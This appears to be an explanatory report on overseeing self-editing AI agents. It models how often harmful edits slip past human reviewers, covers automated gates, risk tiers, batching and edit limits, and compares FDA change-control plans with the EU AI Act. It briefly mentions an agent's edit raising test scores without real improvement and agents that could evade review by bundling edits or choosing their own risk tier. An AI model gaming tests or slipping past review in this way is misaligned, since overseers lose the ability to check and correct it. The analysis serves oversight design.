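
Let h be the share of edits that are harmful, d the share of harmful edits that review stops, and n the number of edits. If the edits are independent of one another, at least one harmful edit gets through with probability

1 − (1 − h × (1 − d))ⁿ.

The table assumes that 1% of edits are harmful. The detection rates come from Anthropic's study of people approving an agent's commands: 17% for testers early in a session, 5% for testers after 50 or more prompts, and 89% for the classifier.

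| Detection rate | 10 edits | 50 edits | 365 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10% | 39% | 97% |
| 5% | 9% | 38% | 97% |
| 17% | 8% | 34% | 95% |
| 89% | 1% | 5% | 33% |

Fatigue makes little difference here. If it lowers a reviewer's detection rate from 17% to 5%, then over 50 edits the chance of missing at least one bad one rises only from 34% to 38%. Without any review the chance is 39%, so even a reviewer who never tired would only slightly reduce it. Rest breaks or fewer prompts would therefore achieve little unless the company also helped its reviewers to recognise bad edits.

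Fatigue would raise the risk of a miss much more for a good reviewer. If her detection rate started at 80% and fell by the same proportion as the testers', to about 24%, the chance of at least one miss over 50 edits would rise from 10% to 32%.

The assumed 1% rate of harmful edits may be far too low. About a quarter of the rules in the Self-Healing Harness that went through a conclusive replay improved one thing and damaged another. If 10% of edits were harmful, the chance of missing at least one harmful edit in 50 edits would be 99% at a detection rate of 17%, and 42% at a detection rate of 89%.

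The detection rates may not carry over either. In the model, the manager has 16 minutes per edit, while Anthropic's testers were answering prompts in the middle of a coding task. With more time, she might catch more of the obvious faults. People have also done better with commands in a browser game. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from about 40,000 plays. If the manager missed one harmful edit in three, the chance of a miss over 50 edits would be about 15%. But the players expected threats, and the article notes that several prompts lacked the context needed to judge them.

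Slower reading could be worth the time. In the 2020 static-analysis paper, the detection rate was 68% at a reading speed of about 200 lines an hour and 14% at 700. For 50 edits, the slower speed would add about five hours of reading and cut the chance of a miss from 35% to 15%. This estimate is optimistic if part of the difference in detection rates came from having a colleague read the code.

### Automatic gates and tiers by risk

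*AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, recommends running automated checks before any human approval, so that reviewers don't spend time on changes that fail. For example, at 10 minutes per rule, a person would need 384 hours to review all 2,306 rules proposed in the Self-Healing Harness, but 207 hours to review only the 1,244 that the software kept. The time saved varies with the model and the task. In tests by Tayebati and colleagues on everyday apps and customer service, the software kept between 34% and 63% of the rules.

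Human review after a strong gate may add little. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. If those rates applied to self-edits, adding a human reviewer would reduce the chance of a miss over 50 edits from 5.4% to 5.1%. The gate may also come to replace the reviewer, as automated review partly replaced human review at the company that He and colleagues studied.

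AWS also advises against requiring human approval for every change, because this slows the work and tempts people to bypass the process. It recommends three tiers:

- Low-risk changes, such as minor wording edits, need only automated checks.
- Medium-risk changes, such as a new tool integration, also need a colleague's review.
- High-risk changes, such as greater autonomy or altered safety limits, need approval from several people, including the technical lead and the business owner.

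Suppose 40 of the 56 edits are low-risk, 12 are medium-risk, and four are high-risk and need two readers each. Review then takes 5.3 hours instead of 14.9. But the company has to recognise a risky edit before anyone has reviewed it. Tuesday's edit, which makes the support agent accept the customer's own delivery date, could pass for a minor wording change. If half of all harmful edits landed in the low tier and the automated checks missed them, the chance of missing at least one harmful edit over 50 edits would be 22%, even with perfect review of everything else. A safer rule would put any edit that affects payments in a higher tier, however short it is, and the agent should not choose the tier for its own edits.

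### Batches, samples and weekly limits

Reviewing edits in batches saves review hours, but bad edits take longer to stop. With a review every Friday, an edit waits three and a half days on average. If edits take effect only after approval, useful repairs are delayed by that long. If they take effect at once, a bad rule at a shop with 500 conversations a day applies to an average of 1,750 conversations before anyone reviews the rule.

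Large batches are also harder to review well. In the Cisco study, according to notes at mikeconley.ca, developers found relatively many defects when reviewing fewer than 200 lines, and fewer when they had a lot of code to read. A weekly diff of 200 lines is about at that limit, and a monthly one would probably exceed it. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues add that larger batches are more likely to fail their tests, after which someone has to find the faulty change or split the batch and retry.

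Reading a random sample of edits is better for revealing frequent faults than for stopping rare ones. If the manager reads 11 of the 56 edits, she needs about three hours, but even a perfect reader would catch, on average, only a fifth of the harmful ones. If all 11 are sound, the agent's true rate of harmful edits could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. She would need about 300 sound edits in a row to conclude that the rate is below 1%.

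Bodkin and colleagues propose a different use of samples, which they call comprehension audits. Independent auditors choose an important piece of work, and the people responsible have to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops, along with any release that depends on it, until they can. An auditor at the shop might ask the manager why the agent no longer looks up tracking records. Her answer would show whether anyone understands the current agent, which a record of approvals cannot show. But because auditors choose important work rather than a random sample, the results would not give a reliable estimate of how many edits are harmful.

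The company can also limit how many edits the agent may make. If the manager has two hours a week, she can review seven edits at 16 minutes each, or 35 over five weeks. Reducing the total from 56 to 35 lowers the chance of a miss from 37% to 25% at a detection rate of 17%, and it cuts the number of possible pairs from 1,540 to 595. But the agent then can't make the other 21 edits, some of which would have helped customers. The limit should apply to lines as well as edits, since the agent could otherwise put several changes into one long edit. It also needs an exception for urgent repairs, which are the edits most likely to get a hurried review.

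A company can combine these methods. In the model, the manager could read the four high-risk edits before they take effect (1.1 hours), one combined diff a week (6.7 hours in total), and the whole agent once at the end (6.7 hours). This would take 14.4 hours, half an hour less than reading 56 separate diffs, and would also show her how the surviving edits fit together. However, she would see most of the edits only after they had reached customers.

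## Approving a plan of future changes: medical devices and the EU AI Act

A reviewer who can't read every edit can instead decide in advance which changes are acceptable and how the developer must test them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this for medical devices under a predetermined change control plan, and the EU's AI Act contains a similar rule. In both systems, a company that follows its plan can change a product without a new assessment.

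### Locked and adaptive algorithms

In April 2019, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical software that learns. According to JD Supra, the paper distinguished "locked" algorithms from those, usually called adaptive, that keep learning in use and so change their output. A locked algorithm is frozen, while an adaptive one modifies itself in use, though it usually changes its weights rather than a harness.

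Hogan Lovells' *An intelligent approach for regulating medical device AI* (2019) notes that before its 2019 proposal, FDA had cleared or approved only locked algorithms. MedTech Dive reported that Scott Gottlieb, then the head of FDA, suggested that relying on manufacturers' periodic updates could delay the benefits of software that learns. Under FDA's proposal, the agency would review two documents in advance, one stating what may change and the other stating how. *FDA Proposes Regulatory Framework for AI- and Machine Learning-Driven SaMD* (Mulero, 2019) calls these pre-specifications and algorithm change protocols, respectively.

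FDA was unsure whether it had the power to approve a plan of future changes. Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019) quotes the agency's warning that the approach "may require additional statutory authority". Congress provided that authority in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer with an authorised plan can now make the planned changes without submitting the new application they would otherwise require.

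The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It describes the same three parts as the December 2024 edition. It also includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The guidance isn't binding, but a company that departs from its authorised plan risks legal action, including seizure of the device.

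### The three parts of a plan

The December 2024 edition explains each part in detail:

- The **description of modifications** lists the planned changes. FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the company can test. The description also states how often the changes will happen, whether software or people will put them into effect, and whether every device will receive them.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
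- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the changes affect one another, and describes their cumulative effect.

If a change fails its test, the company must record the failure and leave the change out. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. Without this limit, a faulty change might eventually pass by luck after many attempts, as a resubmitted commit in Ouroboros could.

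FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest modified version. Comparison with the original reveals small losses that have built up over several updates, the kind of loss that HarnessX's gate missed.

A short list of changes makes the impact assessment manageable. Five planned changes form ten pairs, so a company can examine every pair, whereas the 56 edits in the previous section's model form 1,540 pairs.

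The manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation to change the plan itself, so it can't lower a pass mark to let through a promising update that has just missed it.

### Changes inside and outside the plan

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors the vital signs of patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms. Its sensitivity, the share of unstable episodes detected, must stay within a set margin of the original device's. The table shows two possible changes to this monitor and one to software that recommends ventilator settings.

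| Change | Listed in the plan | Protocol followed | New application |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor gives fewer false alarms and its sensitivity stays within the margin | Yes | Yes | No |
| The monitor can also predict instability, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this | No | No method specified | Yes |
| The ventilator software is retrained for one group of patients, but the company judges its accuracy against a different standard from the planned one | Yes | No | Yes |

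The second change is an improvement, and the monitor still detects as many episodes as before. But FDA authorised only specific changes, and nobody had agreed on how to test predictions.

The margin for the first change runs from the original device, so ten updates together may lose no more sensitivity than a single one.

### A lung-scan device updated under its plan

The Fibresolve software analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA, carried out under a plan. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

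Version 1 used only the scans. Version 2 combined the old model with a new one that also used the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The protocol required evidence that version 2 was no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1, both at detecting the disease and at ruling it out. Version 2 also had to meet the original device's accuracy targets.

The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 cases of the disease, and version 1 detected 34. Version 2 correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of the other patients, compared with 86.6% for version 1. These gains could be due to chance, but the results rule out a loss of ten percentage points.

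The margin was generous enough that, with the same statistical uncertainty, version 2 could have detected about four fewer cases than version 1 and still passed this part of the test. Before approving a plan, a reviewer therefore has to examine the pass marks as carefully as the list of changes.

Testing both versions on the same set of patients makes the comparison more precise, but the set becomes less useful each time the company reuses it, because developers learn from the results. FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this. A company that tests an agent's edits on the same saved conversations every night would face the problem much sooner.

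### Automatic changes and the number of plans

FDA's guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, including devices that adapt continuously to new data. The agency says it will consider plans for these changes, but acknowledges that automatic changes add complexity. It suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" for automatic updates. Its questions for manufacturers include how they will monitor a device after each update and whether they have a rollback plan. In a webinar published as FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), staff encouraged companies to discuss automatic changes with the agency before applying.

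*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that an authorised plan doesn't cover new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

Researchers found authorised plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). For 72% of the plans, public documents mentioned all four elements that the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment, and a way of notifying users. The researchers think the low number of plans reflects barriers that nobody has yet identified. The published figures don't separate plans for automatic changes from the rest, so they don't show how much experience FDA has with devices that modify themselves.

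### Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act

Before a company sells a high-risk AI system in the EU, the AI Act requires a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's rules. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

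Article 43(4) also covers systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Under Annex IV, that documentation must include a detailed description of these changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

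For example, the Act treats software that sets priorities for emergency calls as high-risk. Suppose the provider documents that the software will adjust the weight it gives certain symptoms every week, within stated limits. An adjustment within those limits needs no new assessment. If the software starts using callers' postcodes, which the documentation doesn't mention, and becomes less accurate in some districts as a result, the provider probably needs a new assessment.

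Khan and Saeed (2026) note in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the guidance and technical standards supporting the Act are still developing. Much will depend on how strictly assessors read "detailed", because a phrase such as "the system will improve its rules" could cover almost any edit. AI in a medical device is high-risk under the Act only if the device needs an outside assessment, but providers can assess most other high-risk systems themselves.

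These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as emergency dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Khan and Saeed add that the amendment lets the European Commission limit some requirements for such products if other EU law gives equivalent protection.

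### A plan for the support agent

The online shop's support agent is not a medical device and would probably not count as high-risk in the EU, so neither law would require a plan for it, though its manager could still use one.

Some edits are easy to describe in advance. The manager could let the agent choose the refund amount above which a colleague must confirm, from $50 to $100 in steps of $10. She could also let it count the 30 days from either the order or the delivery. These choices allow 6 × 2 = 12 versions, and the shop can test all of them on its 400 saved conversations before she approves the plan.

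Under this plan, Monday's edit, which counts the days from delivery, would take effect without further review. Tuesday's exception for customers' own dates and Wednesday's removal of the tracking lookup are not on the list, so both would need the manager's approval before taking effect.

The time saved depends on how many edits the plan covers. In the previous section's model, the manager needs 16 minutes to review each edit. If she spends five hours on the plan, it must cover at least 19 edits to save her time. If it covers 40 of the 56, her total time falls from 14.9 hours to about 9.3. Each revision of the plan takes more of her time, though, so she might save nothing if the agent's useful edits keep falling outside it.

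### Edits that nobody can list in advance

Much of the value of an agent that writes its own prompts and code comes from changes that nobody thought of beforehand. If a plan allowed "any edit that improves customer service", the manager would not know what she had approved. The plan would also go against FDA's advice to list specific changes that the company can test. The company can test a numerical threshold at its lowest and highest values, but new code has no such limits.

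Defenders of advance approval can reply that a plan can limit which files the agent may change, which permissions it has, and which tests each new version must pass, without describing the edits themselves. AllPath's frozen fields and Ouroboros's owner-set modes are limits of this kind. Medical devices already depend on such limits to some extent, since nobody can read a change to a model's weights the way they would read a code diff. Fibresolve's update added an entire new model, and the plan controlled that model through its inputs, purpose and test results.

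Limits on permissions are the most convincing part of this reply because they apply no matter what the agent writes. Suppose the agent cannot edit the payment software, which caps each refund at $100 and total refunds at $2,000 a day. If the shop takes eight days to notice a bad rule, the agent can pay out at most $16,000 in that time.

But a bad rule can go unnoticed if its refunds stay under the caps. The refunds in the earlier rollback example averaged $40 and totaled about $1,000 a day, so neither cap would have stopped them.

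Tests are also less reliable for an open-ended agent than for a medical device. FDA's monitor has one task, and doctors can later determine whether a patient was unstable. A support agent does many things, and new code can introduce a fault that none of the planned tests measures. New code can also raise the agent's test scores without improving what the tests are meant to measure, as happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114.

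The manager could therefore approve limits and tests for ordinary edits, and require a new approval whenever the agent adds or removes a tool, uses a new source of data, or takes on a new kind of task. Software can detect a change to the list of tools whatever the reason for it, so Wednesday's edit would go to her for approval. Tuesday's edit might not, because it changes only the wording of the prompt.
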